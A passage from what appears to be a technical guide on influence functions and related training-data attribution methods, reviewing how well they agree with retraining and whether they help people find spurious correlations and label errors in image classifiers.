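| Time to train 10 to 100 networks, average behaviour of interest | TRAK | Training, plus one pass of gradients per network | Nonlinear effects, detail lost in projection |
| Repeatable, smooth training and a few groups to explain | MAGIC | About one training run per group | Effects of large removals |
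| Small networks, reference scores needed | Datamodels | Thousands of training runs | Interactions between training images |

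## Checking the scores against retraining

The direct way to check influence scores is leave-one-out retraining, which means retraining the model without one training image at a time, for a sample of images, and comparing each change in loss with that image's score. The scores usually agree with the measured changes for logistic regression, but for deep networks they sometimes agree and sometimes bear no relation to them. Researchers disagree about how much this mismatch matters.

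### Why the assumptions fail for deep networks

The derivation assumed that training had reached a minimum, that there was only one, and that the change in an image's weight was infinitely small.

Training usually stops before the gradient of the training loss reaches zero. Retraining without an image then also changes how far training gets, which alone can change the test loss. Away from a minimum, the Hessian can also have negative eigenvalues. The score divides by each eigenvalue, so a negative one makes a helpful image count as harmful along that direction.

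A network with more weights than training images has many minima that fit the data about equally well. Retraining from a new random start leads to a different minimum, which changes individual predictions even if the training set stays the same. Around each minimum, the loss is nearly flat in many directions, which makes the influence scores erratic unless damping is used. Damping gives these directions too little weight, which matters most for rare images.

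Influence scores also extrapolate from an infinitesimal change in an image's weight to its full removal. The resulting error is small for one image among thousands, but it grows with the number of images removed.

### How well scores and retraining agree

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence scores with retraining results for networks of increasing size. They measured agreement mainly by rank correlation, which is 1 if the scores and the retrained losses rank the training images in the same order and 0 if the two rankings are unrelated. To save time, they continued training from the existing weights after removing an image instead of starting over.

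The study's smallest network classified iris flowers and had a single hidden layer of five units, so the exact Hessian could be used. The correlation between influence scores and retraining results was 0.97 with weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and 0.51 without it. It fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as a network's width increased from 8 units to 50, and it also fell with depth.

For the image networks, the 40 training images with the highest scores for a given test image were removed one at a time. The table gives the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, for the test image with the highest loss and for one with a median loss.

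| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN (2,600 weights) | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

Each rank correlation comes from one test image and only 40 removals, so chance alone shifts it by about 0.16 and the smaller differences mean little. Agreement clearly declines from small networks to large ones, at least on MNIST. It is unclear whether weight decay helps, since ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached 0.69 without it. Agreement was usually better for the test image with the highest loss, which is encouraging because diagnosis starts from mistakes. It was also much better for the most influential training images than for those with unremarkable scores.

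On ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs, Basu and colleagues found a correlation below 0.15 between the scores and the retraining results for both test images they tried. But the retraining itself was unreliable here. When they trained the same network for two more epochs (passes through the data) without removing anything, the loss on one of the test images fell by 0.679. Removing a single photograph is unlikely to change the loss that much, so they suggested removing groups of images instead.

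### What the scores approximate instead

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, agreed that the scores often fail to match retraining and looked for the source of the mismatch. They changed the retraining procedure step by step until it matched what the score computes, and measured how far the network's outputs moved at each step:

1. Start from the trained weights instead of from scratch.
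2. Penalise movement away from those weights, which is what damping amounts to.
3. Replace the training loss with one for which the current weights are already optimal.
4. Treat the response to the removal as linear.
5. Solve for H⁻¹v only approximately.

Across all the tasks Bae and colleagues tested, most of the mismatch between influence scores and retraining came from the starting point, the damping and the unfinished training. They argue that these three factors change which quantity is being estimated, and that only linearisation and approximate solving cause errors in estimating it.

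Their name for the changed question is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Let θˢ be the weights where training stopped, and f(x, θ) the network's outputs for image x. The PBRF for removing image z′ is the θ that minimises

(1/n) × Σᵢ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) − (1/n) × L(z′, θ) + (λ/2) × |θ − θˢ|².

The middle term rewards a higher loss on z′, which undoes the image's effect on training. The last term keeps the weights near their old values, and λ is the damping. In the first term, D is the Bregman divergence

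D(u, v) = L(u) − L(v) − ∇L(v)ᵀ(u − v),

where L is the loss as a function of the outputs. D measures how far the loss at the new outputs u lies above a straight-line extrapolation from the old outputs v. It is zero when the outputs haven't changed. It is never negative, because the usual losses are bowl-shaped as functions of the outputs even though they are not bowl-shaped as functions of the weights. For a classifier, minimising this term amounts to training on the network's own predicted probabilities in place of the labels.

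The PBRF describes how this network would change if it had to get worse at z′ while keeping its other predictions and its weights close to what they are now. Without the middle term, the objective has a minimum at θˢ by construction, even if training had not finished. The same derivation then gives the usual influence score with H replaced by G + λI. G is the Gauss–Newton matrix, the part of the Hessian that remains when the outputs are treated as linear in the weights, and it has no negative eigenvalues.

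Bae and colleagues removed 20 random training images, one at a time, from a tenth of MNIST. These are the rank correlations between the changes in test loss that influence functions predicted and three possible reference values:

| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained weights | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
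| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

Most random images have very little effect on any one prediction, so this is a harder test than using the 40 highest-scoring images, as Basu and colleagues did. This makes the poor match with retraining less surprising.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the reinterpretation for language models, and a November 2026 survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, presents it as a way around the poor practical performance of the original form. The reinterpretation makes the scores meaningful as a description of an existing network. It is less useful to someone who plans to delete images and train a new classifier, because they need to know the result of retraining.

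### Different seeds, different scores

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, trained the same small convolutional network from several random initializations on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones. For influence functions with the exact Hessian, the average rank correlation between two networks' scores was 0.014. Leave-one-out retraining was almost as inconsistent, at 0.037, while TracIn reached 0.83. Changing only the order of the training images or the batch size also left the influence scores almost uncorrelated. The top tenth of the ranking was somewhat more stable, with two networks sharing 26% of it, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The task was very easy, so few individual images can have mattered much. Scores might be more stable for a classifier with real failures.

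K and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over networks. To test this, they compared the average over 20 networks with the average over another 20. For TracIn, the correlation was 0.94, up from 0.75 for pairs of single networks, and the overlap in the top tenth rose from 62% to 82%. Averaging did not help influence functions, whose correlation stayed near zero. For leave-one-out retraining, the correlation rose only from 0.05 to 0.13.

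Consistent scores can still be wrong. K and Søgaard also added a marker to some training images of one class and gave them the other class's label to create a spurious correlation. They checked whether the averaged scores identified those images as the main influences on marked test images. Influence functions passed this test on the digits but failed it on a second dataset, of handwritten letters. Plain gradient products also failed on the letters, although their scores from two sets of 20 networks had a correlation of 0.98 in the stability test.

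### Removing many images at once

A bias usually comes from many images, so the accuracy of group predictions matters most. The standard estimate for a group is the sum of its members' scores. In the ten-image example, this is what happens to the misclassified test image when bias-aligned images are missing:

| Aligned images removed | Predicted change in loss | Change after refitting | Predicted output | Output after refitting |
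|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.017 | −0.018 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| 4 | −0.067 | −0.093 | −0.14 | −0.11 |
| 8 | −0.134 | −0.297 | −0.08 | +0.09 |

For eight images, the estimate has the right sign but predicts less than half the improvement. It also predicts that the test image will stay misclassified even after all nine aligned images are removed, whereas removing seven and refitting is enough to correct it.

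The estimate falls short because it uses the original Hessian throughout, while each removal leaves fewer images to hold the weights in place. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, worked out the size of this effect for m identical copies of an image with features x:

actual change in the test output ≈ predicted change / (1 − mh), where h = c × xᵀH⁻¹x / n,

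and c is the second derivative of the loss with respect to the removed image's output, which is 1 for half the squared error. For an aligned image h is 0.075, so removing eight multiplies the predicted change in output by 1/(1 − 0.60), or 2.5. The loss flattens as the output approaches its target, which is why the loss changes by only 2.2 times the prediction.

Koh and colleagues then tested group predictions for logistic regression on five datasets, including MNIST and photographs of dogs and fish. They removed 1,700 different groups from each dataset, ranging in size from 0.25% to 25% of the training data. Most groups were chosen so that their members shared a feature value, fell in the same cluster or all had a strong influence on one test example. The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.89 to 0.99, although the predicted sizes of the effects were often far off.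 The estimates tended to be too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. A bias diagnosis looks for those groups, so its estimates are not a safe lower bound on the actual effects.

However, summed scores can rank a group of rare images and a group of common ones in the wrong order, because the multiplier 1/(1 − mh) is largest when few of the remaining images resemble the removed ones. In the ten-image example, h is 0.158 for the conflicting image, twice the value for an aligned one. Koh and colleagues constructed artificial data on which the predictions correlated poorly with a much more accurate approximation, even though each group consisted of copies of one example. In another construction, some predictions had the wrong sign. A stronger penalty on the weights limits how much the multipliers can differ. Koh and colleagues left open whether their findings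 would hold for neural networks.

In later work, the accuracy of the scores depends on which groups are removed and what the scores are compared with. Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026), in *Groups Don't Move as One*, removed random 1% groups from CIFAR-10 and compared the summed scores for a ResNet-9 with the PBRF. The sums ranked the groups accurately but were less accurate about the size of the effects. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, removed groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch. Across six combinations of dataset and model, the rank correlation ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero, and TRAK and TracIn did about as well as influence functions. Bias diagnosis is closer to this second, harder test, because the flagged images tend to be alike and the aim is a retrained classifier.

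Heo and colleagues improved the correlation by up to 0.67 by adding a term for the curvature of the test loss. But in the ten-image example, the term changes the prediction for eight images from −0.134 to −0.128, further from the true value of −0.297, because the main error is in the estimate of how far the weights move.

A sum can also hide differences among the scores in a group. A total near zero may mean that no image matters, or that large helpful and harmful effects cancel. Choi and colleagues found that the error in the sum tended to be larger when the scores within the group varied more, so the spread is worth reporting along with the total.

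Large changes to the training data remain a problem even with better derivatives. Ilyas and Engstrom report that even MAGIC's predictions get worse when 20% of the training data is removed, because a linear prediction cannot capture a nonlinear response.

### The linear datamodeling score

The linear datamodeling score (LDS), which Park and colleagues introduced along with TRAK, is now the standard measure of accuracy. To compute it, draw m random subsets S₁ to Sₘ of the training set, often halves, and train a network on each. Record the output f(z; Sⱼ) for a test image z. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the attribution scores τᵢ of the images in it,

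g(Sⱼ) = Σ τᵢ over the images i in Sⱼ,

and the LDS is the rank correlation between the two lists:

LDS(z) = ρ( [f(z; S₁), …, f(z; Sₘ)], [g(S₁), …, g(Sₘ)] ).

Researchers usually report the average correlation over many test images. If positive scores mark helpful images, f should be the margin or the negative loss. Otherwise, the correlation will have the wrong sign. Park and colleagues estimate that 100 to 500 networks are needed.

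In November 2026, Vary and colleagues showed that the usual procedure understates how good a method is. Suppose the random seed causes v times as much variance in the output as the choice of subset does, and the evaluator averages R retrainings per subset. The ordinary (Pearson) correlation then comes out as

measured correlation = true correlation / √(1 + v/R).

At the CIFAR-10 value of v, about 3.4, a perfect method would score only 0.48 with one retraining per subset and 0.77 with five. The correction needs at least two retrainings per subset because it estimates the seed variance from the spread among retrainings on the same subset. It then subtracts the seed variance's contribution from the variance between subset averages and converts the result to a rank correlation.

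Using few subsets also biases the measured rank correlation. With m subsets, it differs from the true value ρ by 3(K − ρ)/(m + 1) on average, where K is Kendall's correlation, the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. K is usually closer to zero than ρ, so the bias is usually toward zero. For normally distributed data with a true rank correlation of 0.50, four subsets would give 0.41 on average. The unbiased estimate is ((m + 1)ρ̂ − 3K̂)/(m − 2), where ρ̂ and K̂ are the measured values.

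Vary and colleagues tested both corrections on CIFAR-10 with 300 subsets, 40 trained ResNet-9s for each subset, and 2,000 test images. For TRAK, the subset correction reduced the typical error to 3.2% with four subsets, and 32 corrected subsets were as accurate as 96 uncorrected ones. For EK-FAC, correcting for seed noise with two retrainings per subset removed much of the bias that remained even after averaging 20 retrainings. SOURCE, which approximates the training run from a few checkpoints, benefited from the subset correction about as much as the other two. Vary and colleagues also forecast how much averaging scores over more networks would improve the LDS. Their forecasts, based on two networks, or five for single-network TRAK, were within 0.008 of the measured values.

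The accuracy with four subsets depends on averaging over 2,000 test images. Predicting a single quantity, such as the average margin on waterbirds on land, will require many more subsets.

The LDS is also a poor test of how well a method predicts the effect of removing a bias. A random half of the Waterbirds training set nearly always contains between 20 and 36 of the 56 waterbirds on land, so all the networks learn from similarly biased data. A method could score well on such subsets and still mispredict the effect of removing several hundred images of waterbirds on water.

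### Testing a flagged set

The flagged images are therefore worth testing directly, which takes a few dozen training runs. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) describes a similar test in which researchers retrained after removing the most influential 10% of the training examples, the least influential 10% or a random 10%. Test performance was significantly lower after removing the most influential examples than after either of the other removals.

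For a suspected bias, the test could go as follows:

1. Divide the validation images of the failing kind into two halves. Use one half to compute the scores and keep the other for measuring the result.
2. Remove the flagged images and retrain with ten different seeds.
3. Do ten more runs, each without a new random set that has the same number of images from each class as the flagged set.
4. Retrain ten times on the full dataset, to see whether either kind of removal helps at all.
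5. Compare the average loss and accuracy on the half kept for measuring.

Every run should use the same number of training steps, because a smaller dataset makes each epoch shorter. Matching the class mix also matters, because removing images of one class can by itself change how often the classifier predicts that class. Koh and colleagues saw this in a text dataset, where removing a large group with a single label improved accuracy on one class and reduced it on the other.

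The standard error of the difference in mean accuracy between flagged and random removal is √(s₁²/10 + s₂²/10), where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations across the two sets of ten runs. If both standard deviations are 2 points for accuracy on the failing group, the standard error is 0.9 points, and a difference of less than about 2 points is inconclusive. The actual changes are unlikely to match the predicted ones in size, so the useful evidence is their direction and how they compare with the changes from random removal.

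A random control matched only by class can make the scores look better than they are. Suppose the flagged set consists of 300 waterbirds on water. A random set of 300 waterbirds would include about 285 on water and 15 of the 56 on land, so removing the flagged set could give better results just because it keeps those 15 in the training data. If background labels are available, a second control that removes 300 random waterbirds on water can test for this. If this control does as well as removing the flagged set, the scores identify the right group but not its most harmful images.

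## Tracing single mistakes to training images, and what people can see in them

People usually find suspect training images by studying the classifier's mistakes. The simplest approach is to take one test image that the classifier gets wrong, rank the training images by their influence on it, and look at both ends of the ranking. This can confirm a suspicion about the data, but there is little evidence that it reveals biases nobody suspected.

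### The procedure

Suppose the classifier predicts class B for a test image of class A. A diagnosis could go as follows:

1. Check the test image's own label. If it is wrong, the supposed mistake may be a correct prediction.
2. Score every training image by its influence on the loss for the true label, A.
3. Look at the 20 or so most harmful training images (those with the most negative scores) and the 20 most helpful, along with their labels, losses and any recorded attributes.
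4. For comparison, look at a random sample of training images with the same labels.
5. Average the scores over all test images of class A that the classifier assigns to B, and look at both ends of that ranking too.

The random sample serves as a baseline, because a feature can be common in the ranking simply because it is common in the dataset. About 95% of the waterbirds in the Waterbirds dataset are on water, so a random list of twenty waterbirds would also have about nineteen on water.

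Some published rankings use the loss for the predicted label instead of the true one. With two classes, this exactly reverses the order, because the loss gradients for the two labels point in opposite directions. With more classes, the rankings can differ in other ways, because a training image can be evidence against the true label A without being evidence for the predicted label B.

A ranking can also show how a classifier reached a correct answer. Koh and Liang trained two classifiers to tell dogs from fish, using 900 photographs of each. One was the Inception network with only its top layer trained. The other was a support vector machine (SVM), an older kind of classifier, that judged similarity by comparing pixels. They picked a fish photograph that both models classified correctly.

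For the SVM, training images whose pixels differed greatly from the test image's had almost no influence. Among the closer images, fish mostly helped the prediction and dogs mostly harmed it. For Inception, influence depended much less on pixel distance. Its two most helpful images shared the distinctive features of clownfish, while the SVM's matched the test image only superficially. Two models can therefore classify an image the same way for very different reasons, only one of which is likely to generalize to new photographs.

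Some of Inception's most helpful training images were dogs whose features in the network were very different from those of the fish. This fits the formula for two-class logistic regression, where different labels and a negative feature product xᵀA⁻¹x′ together give a positive score. An image from the other class that ranks as helpful therefore doesn't necessarily mean the estimate is bad.

### What each fault looks like in a ranking

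The theory and the published examples suggest the following patterns when the classifier predicts B for an image of class A. They are starting points for a diagnosis, and nobody has tested them as rules.

| Fault | Most harmful training images | Most helpful training images |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious correlation | Correctly labelled images with the usual pairing of class and attribute (landbirds on land, waterbirds on water) | Bias-conflicting images, such as waterbirds on land |
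| Wrong labels | Images that show an A but have the label B | Images of A with the right label |
| Similar classes | Sound images of B that resemble the test image | Sound images of A that resemble it |
| Under-represented group | Any images from the same group with label B | A handful of images from the same group with label A, with scores far above the rest |

A spurious correlation is the easiest of these to miss. Each bias-aligned image does only a little harm, so few of them may rank among the 20 most harmful images even if together they cause the mistake. If group labels exist, it helps to add up the influence scores in each group, or to count how many of the 500 most harmful images come from each group.

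For an under-represented group, the sizes of the influence scores are as informative as the images. In Koh and Liang's hospital data, four children in the training set had scores far larger in magnitude than those of all other patients. The three who had been readmitted strongly harmed the prediction for the misclassified child, while the fourth, who had not been readmitted, strongly helped it.

Someone who can judge the pictures has to tell a wrong label from a confusion between similar classes. Anyone can see that a handwritten nine is mislabeled as a four, but it may take a radiologist to see that an X-ray labeled clear shows fluid around the lungs.

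One ranking can also suggest two causes for a mistake. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) looked for the training images that led their network to classify a photograph of a sheep as a dog. They used a related score, the cosine of the angle between the loss gradients of the sheep photograph and each training image. The two most harmful training images were a dalmatian that looked similar to the sheep and a picture containing both a dog and a sheep. The dalmatian is a sound training image, but the second picture is ambiguous because each image can have only one label.

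### Averaging over one kind of mistake

A single mistake may have causes specific to that image. Averaging over all A-to-B mistakes highlights the training images that contribute to many of them. Users also seem to want this. For *Towards User-Focused Research in Training Data Attribution for Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Nguyen, Bertram and colleagues (2024) interviewed ten people who work with machine learning and surveyed 31 model developers. Participants generally preferred attribution to groups of training examples over attribution to single ones.

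*Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2018) describes a class confusion with a shared cause. The network misclassified 15 antelope photographs, 12 of them as deer. For all 12, the same four training images were among the strongest influences against "antelope". Each of these four images showed an antelope with another animal, such as an elephant, and was labeled as the other animal.

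Their method differs from influence functions in that it splits up the network's raw score for one class instead of estimating a change in loss. The contribution of a training image to the score for class c is

(y′_c − p′_c) × xᵀx′ / (2λn),

where x and x′ are the final-layer features of the test and training images, y′_c is 1 if the training image has label c and 0 otherwise, p′_c is the probability the network gives to c for the training image, and λ is the strength of the penalty on the final layer's weights. For a picture labelled "elephant" that also shows an antelope, y′ for antelope is 0. If the network recognises the antelope, p′ is well above 0 and the features match those of other antelopes, so the contribution is strongly negative.

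The fault here is in the labelling, and allowing several labels per picture or cropping the pictures would fix it. The same formula would be less useful for finding a spurious correlation because, in a ResNet, it makes all training images of the true class appear helpful, as a plain gradient product does.

### Detecting systematic label errors

In February 2026, Jørgensen and colleagues tested whether influence scores, averaged over all misclassified test images, can find label errors that are more common in one class than in another.

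The first experiment used 5,842 handwritten fours and 5,949 nines from MNIST, with a random 20% of the nines relabelled as fours. The researchers tried several networks and chose one with three convolutional layers because the wrong labels clearly hurt its performance. Most of the relabelled images had harmful average scores, and most of the others had helpful ones. A threshold of 0.5 on the harmful side flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.40% of the rest. At those rates, about 96% of the flagged images have a wrong label.

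The ranking was just as clear for the single misclassified digit shown in the paper. The ten most harmful training images were all relabelled nines, and the ten most helpful were all correctly labelled nines.

The second experiment used chest X-rays from the CheXpert collection, with 20% of the positive labels for fluid around the lungs changed to negative. The researchers fine-tuned a pre-trained ResNet-18 and computed the scores from its last layer. The mislabelled X-rays again tended to have more harmful scores, but many correctly labelled ones did too, and the scores separated the two groups much less clearly than they had for the digits.

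In Jørgensen and colleagues' example, only three of the ten most harmful X-rays had changed labels. They consider this better than chance because they put the share of wrong labels at only 20%. That is the share of positive labels they changed, so the share of all labels is nearer 10% if the classes are about equally large. Ten randomly chosen X-rays would then include three or more mislabelled ones about 7% of the time, so this example is weak evidence. Their result for the whole training set is more convincing, because mislabelled X-rays remained over-represented at higher thresholds.

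Jørgensen and colleagues give two possible explanations for the weaker result:

- The network may not have fully learned the complex structures in chest X-rays. The researchers had left out scans with uncertain or missing labels and kept only one scan per patient, which reduced the training data.
- The Hessian covered only the last layer, so the scores could miss relationships learned in deeper layers.

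They suggest including more layers, and leave open whether the approach works on more complex real-world datasets. The images, the network and the Hessian approximation all changed between their two experiments, so the results cannot separate the explanations. Repeating the digit experiment with last-layer scores would show how much the approximation matters.

The task was also easier than it would be in practice because the researchers knew which labels were wrong, so they could see that 0.5 was a good threshold. The size of the scores depends on the network and the damping, so 0.5 has no special meaning elsewhere. Someone who doesn't know which labels are wrong can instead check them in order, starting with the most harmful image, and stop when errors become rare.

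Second, they changed labels only in the training data. Real annotators are likely to have made the same errors in the test set. If a nine in the test set were labelled "four", the network would be marked wrong for calling it a nine, and correctly labelled nines in the training set would appear harmful. A small test set with carefully checked labels avoids this problem. Self-influence, another way to look for label errors, needs no test set.

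### Why the same odd images keep appearing

Some of the harmful X-rays had strange patterns or artefacts. Unusual images like these tend to appear near the top of many rankings, whatever the test image. To see why, write the influence score as a product of lengths and an angle:

s(z′, z) = |∇L(z)| × |H⁻¹∇L(z′)| × cos α,

where α is the angle between the test gradient ∇L(z) and the vector H⁻¹∇L(z′). The first factor is the same for every training image, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The second measures how far the network's weights would move if the training image got a little extra weight, and it doesn't depend on the test image at all.

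Once a network has fitted most of its training images, only a few still have large errors and gradients, usually because they are mislabelled, ambiguous or unlike the rest. Those large errors and gradients can give these images such high influence scores that they outrank better-matched training images for many different test images.

Koh and Liang's data included one such image, a photograph showing both a dog and a fish. The network was 77% confident in the photograph's label, the lowest confidence for any training image; the next lowest was 90%. Koh and Liang changed the photograph's pixels too slightly for a person to notice and retrained the network, which caused it to misclassify 16 of 30 test photographs of a single dog.

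In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) measured how much the rankings overlap. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and listed the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. The lists could have contained up to 50,000 different images but contained only 4,869. The network assigned these images' labels an average probability of just 0.51.

Their correction, relative influence or RelatIF, asks a different question. If reweighting one training image may move the network's weights by at most a distance δ, which image can change the test loss the most? Changing an image's weight by ε moves the network's weights by |ε| × |H⁻¹∇L(z′)|, so |ε| can be at most δ/|H⁻¹∇L(z′)|. The test loss changes by |ε| times the size of the influence score. The relative score is therefore

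s(z′, z) / |H⁻¹∇L(z′)|.

Dividing by this length removes the second factor, so the images are ranked by the angle alone. A second version limits the change in the model's losses instead of the change in its weights, and divides by √s(z′, z′), the square root of the image's self-influence.

With either version, the top-five lists for CIFAR-10 contained about 26,500 different images, and the average probability of their labels rose above 0.9. The lists also became easier to interpret. For a red truck that the network had misclassified as a car, RelatIF returned red cars of a similar shade and shape.

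For each of 100 handwritten test digits, Barshan and colleagues also removed the top-ranked training image and retrained a logistic regression. Removing the image that ordinary influence ranked first raised the loss on the test digit by 0.0106 on average, compared with about 0.0085 for RelatIF's top image. But removing RelatIF's image changed the losses over the training set less than a tenth as much.

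For diagnosing bias, the correction has a cost and a benefit, both visible in the ten-image example. These are the scores for the misclassified test image:

| Score | One bias-aligned image | The bias-conflicting image | Ratio of sizes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary influence | −0.168 | +2.244 | 13.4 |
| Relative to the change in weights | −0.686 | +1.218 | 1.8 |

RelatIF makes the bias-aligned images much more prominent, which helps users find the common images behind a spurious correlation. But the relative score no longer estimates the effect of removing an image, and it gives less weight to rare and mislabelled images, which may be the ones that need attention. Barshan and colleagues suggest that someone working with faulty data may want to see both the RelatIF list and the ordinary influence list.

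The overlap also complicates the search for shared causes. The four antelope pictures could have topped all 12 lists because they caused the confusion with deer, or because the network had large errors on them. One check is whether they also rank highly for mistakes about unrelated animals. If they do, their presence on the 12 lists is weak evidence that they caused the confusion with deer in particular.

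### Finding the relevant part of a training image

Even a well-chosen training image doesn't show which of its features made it influential. To find out, one can differentiate the influence score again, this time with respect to the training example's features. Koh and Liang did this for the four children in the hospital data and found that the feature marking a patient as a child accounted for much of their influence.

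Bacha and George do the same with the pixels of a training image, and average the result over 50 copies with random noise added to get a smoother map. They also tried influence functions, but got mostly atypical images. Their gradient cosine is close to RelatIF with heavy damping, because the damping then outweighs the Hessian and curvature no longer affects the ranking.

To test the maps, the researchers took CIFAR-10 images that a network had not trained on and picked the ones most helpful for given test images. They kept only the 20% of pixels that the map marked as most important, then trained the network for one step on the masked images. This lowered the loss on the test image by 0.08 on average, whereas keeping a random 20% raised it by 0.08.

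They then created a spurious correlation by adding a red square to the corner of training photographs of sheep, and trained a ResNet-18 to tell sheep from cows. The network often classified test photographs of sheep as cows when the square was absent. They made a heat map of one such photograph with Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most affect a prediction, and it mainly highlighted the sheep because there was no square. The most influential training images showed sheep with the red square, and the heat maps of those images highlighted the square.

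This is an advantage of looking at training images, because the cause of a mistake can be something missing from the test image. But Bacha and George had put the square there themselves, so their example doesn't show that someone who didn't know about it would have drawn the right conclusion.

### Can people find a bias nobody suspected?

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested three kinds of explanation: heat maps, concept scores and training images ranked by influence. They used hand X-rays to predict bone age, knee X-rays to grade arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. To create a spurious correlation, they added one of three signals to the training images of a single class:

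- a hospital tag
- a pattern of vertical stripes
- a blurred background.

They confirmed that each model depended on its signal by computing a spurious score. They took images that lacked the signal and that the model didn't assign to the affected class, added the signal, and measured the share that the model then assigned to that class. Models that scored above 0.85 counted as spurious, and those that scored below 0.1 for every signal and class counted as normal.

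Computing influence functions for the full networks would have been slow and possibly inaccurate, so the researchers trained a linear model to imitate each network and computed influence on that. The linear models' outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the networks' outputs. The influence scores therefore come from close imitations, which may miss some of what the networks learned.

To compare rankings, they used a same-class measure, the fraction of top-ranked training images that share the test image's true class. They adapted it from *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020), which proposes minimum requirements for explaining predictions by similar training images. That paper also proposes a stricter requirement for subclasses. If a network sorts pictures into animals and vehicles, the training image that best explains a correctly classified cat should be another cat, not a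 frog.

The same-class measure differed significantly between spurious and normal models only when the test images contained the signal. Someone who doesn't know about the hospital tag and checks only X-rays without it would get no warning from this measure.

Even when the measure does change, the change is misleading. In a spurious model, a tagged test X-ray brings up tagged training X-rays, which all belong to one class. The same-class measure therefore rises, and the model appears to have learned the class better. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this can create "illusory confidence" in a faulty model. Applying the subclass requirement to groups might avoid the problem, but it would need labels for the attribute that nobody suspects.

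They then asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model before. Some were told that the model might rely on a spurious signal, and others were not. Each participant rated how likely they would be to recommend a model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Spurious model, not told | Spurious model, told |
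|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| No explanation | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only the TCAV concept scores led participants to reject the spurious models conclusively, and only when participants already knew about the signal. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies through example images, so it can detect a hospital tag only if someone thinks to test for one. Participants shown ranked training images gave a median rating of 3 in every case, so the images did not visibly help them tell a faulty model from a sound one.

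The test was harder than a typical bias diagnosis in one respect, because participants had to judge a whole model instead of explaining known mistakes. Starting from mistakes can lead people to the relevant images even if they don't already suspect the signal. For example, when the classifier calls a landbird on water a waterbird, the misleading background is visible in the image. But this works only if the test set contains such images. If every pre-puberty X-ray in the training and test data has the hospital tag and no other X-ray does, the classifier makes no mistakes that would draw attention to the tag.

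### Information that people cannot see

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that explanations may contain the relevant information even if people can't use it. They replaced the human judge with a second classifier, which used an explanation to predict whether the model behind it was spurious or clean. The explainer divergence score is this classifier's accuracy, so a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

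They used two datasets of simple computer-drawn shapes and three artefacts: a small square, a vertical stripe, and noise over the whole image. For each artefact, they trained 100 spurious and 100 clean models from different starting weights. They trained the judge on explanations from 70 models of each kind, then tested it on explanations from the other 30 of each kind, using images it had not seen. They used TracIn to find influential training images.

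| Dataset | Artefact | Influential images | Heat maps | Concept extraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Square | 0.887 | 0.799 | 0.715 |
| dSprites | Stripe | 0.881 | 0.831 | 0.707 |
| dSprites | Noise | 0.795 | 0.717 | 0.744 |
| 3dshapes | Square | 0.675 | 1.00 | 0.595 |
| 3dshapes | Stripe | 0.867 | 0.996 | 0.720 |
| 3dshapes | Noise | 0.703 | 0.987 | 0.569 |

All scores are above 0.5, but the ranking of the methods depends on the dataset. Influential images did best on dSprites, and heat maps were almost perfect on 3dshapes.

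The spurious correlation evidently changed which training images mattered even for test images that neither belonged to the affected class nor contained the artefact. When Cardozo and colleagues simulated an idealised method that picks exactly the training images one would expect, the judge scored 0.496 on these test images, no better than guessing. With real influential images, it scored between 0.71 and 0.86 on dSprites and between 0.62 and 0.84 on 3dshapes. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations contain substantial information about spurious signals, but that people often cannot perceive it.

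However, the judge had learned from explanations of 70 models known to depend on the same artefact. A person facing an unsuspected bias has no such examples, because training those models requires already knowing what to look for. The experiments do not test whether a judge trained on squares would recognise a model that relies on stripes, which would be closer to the real problem.

The two studies used different images and attribution methods, so their results are not directly comparable. Together, they show that a spurious signal can leave a detectable trace in the highest-ranked training images, but that people who don't already know the signal do not reliably notice it there. Ranked images are therefore more useful for checking a suspected signal than for discovering an unknown one, and finding nothing odd in them is poor evidence that a classifier is sound.

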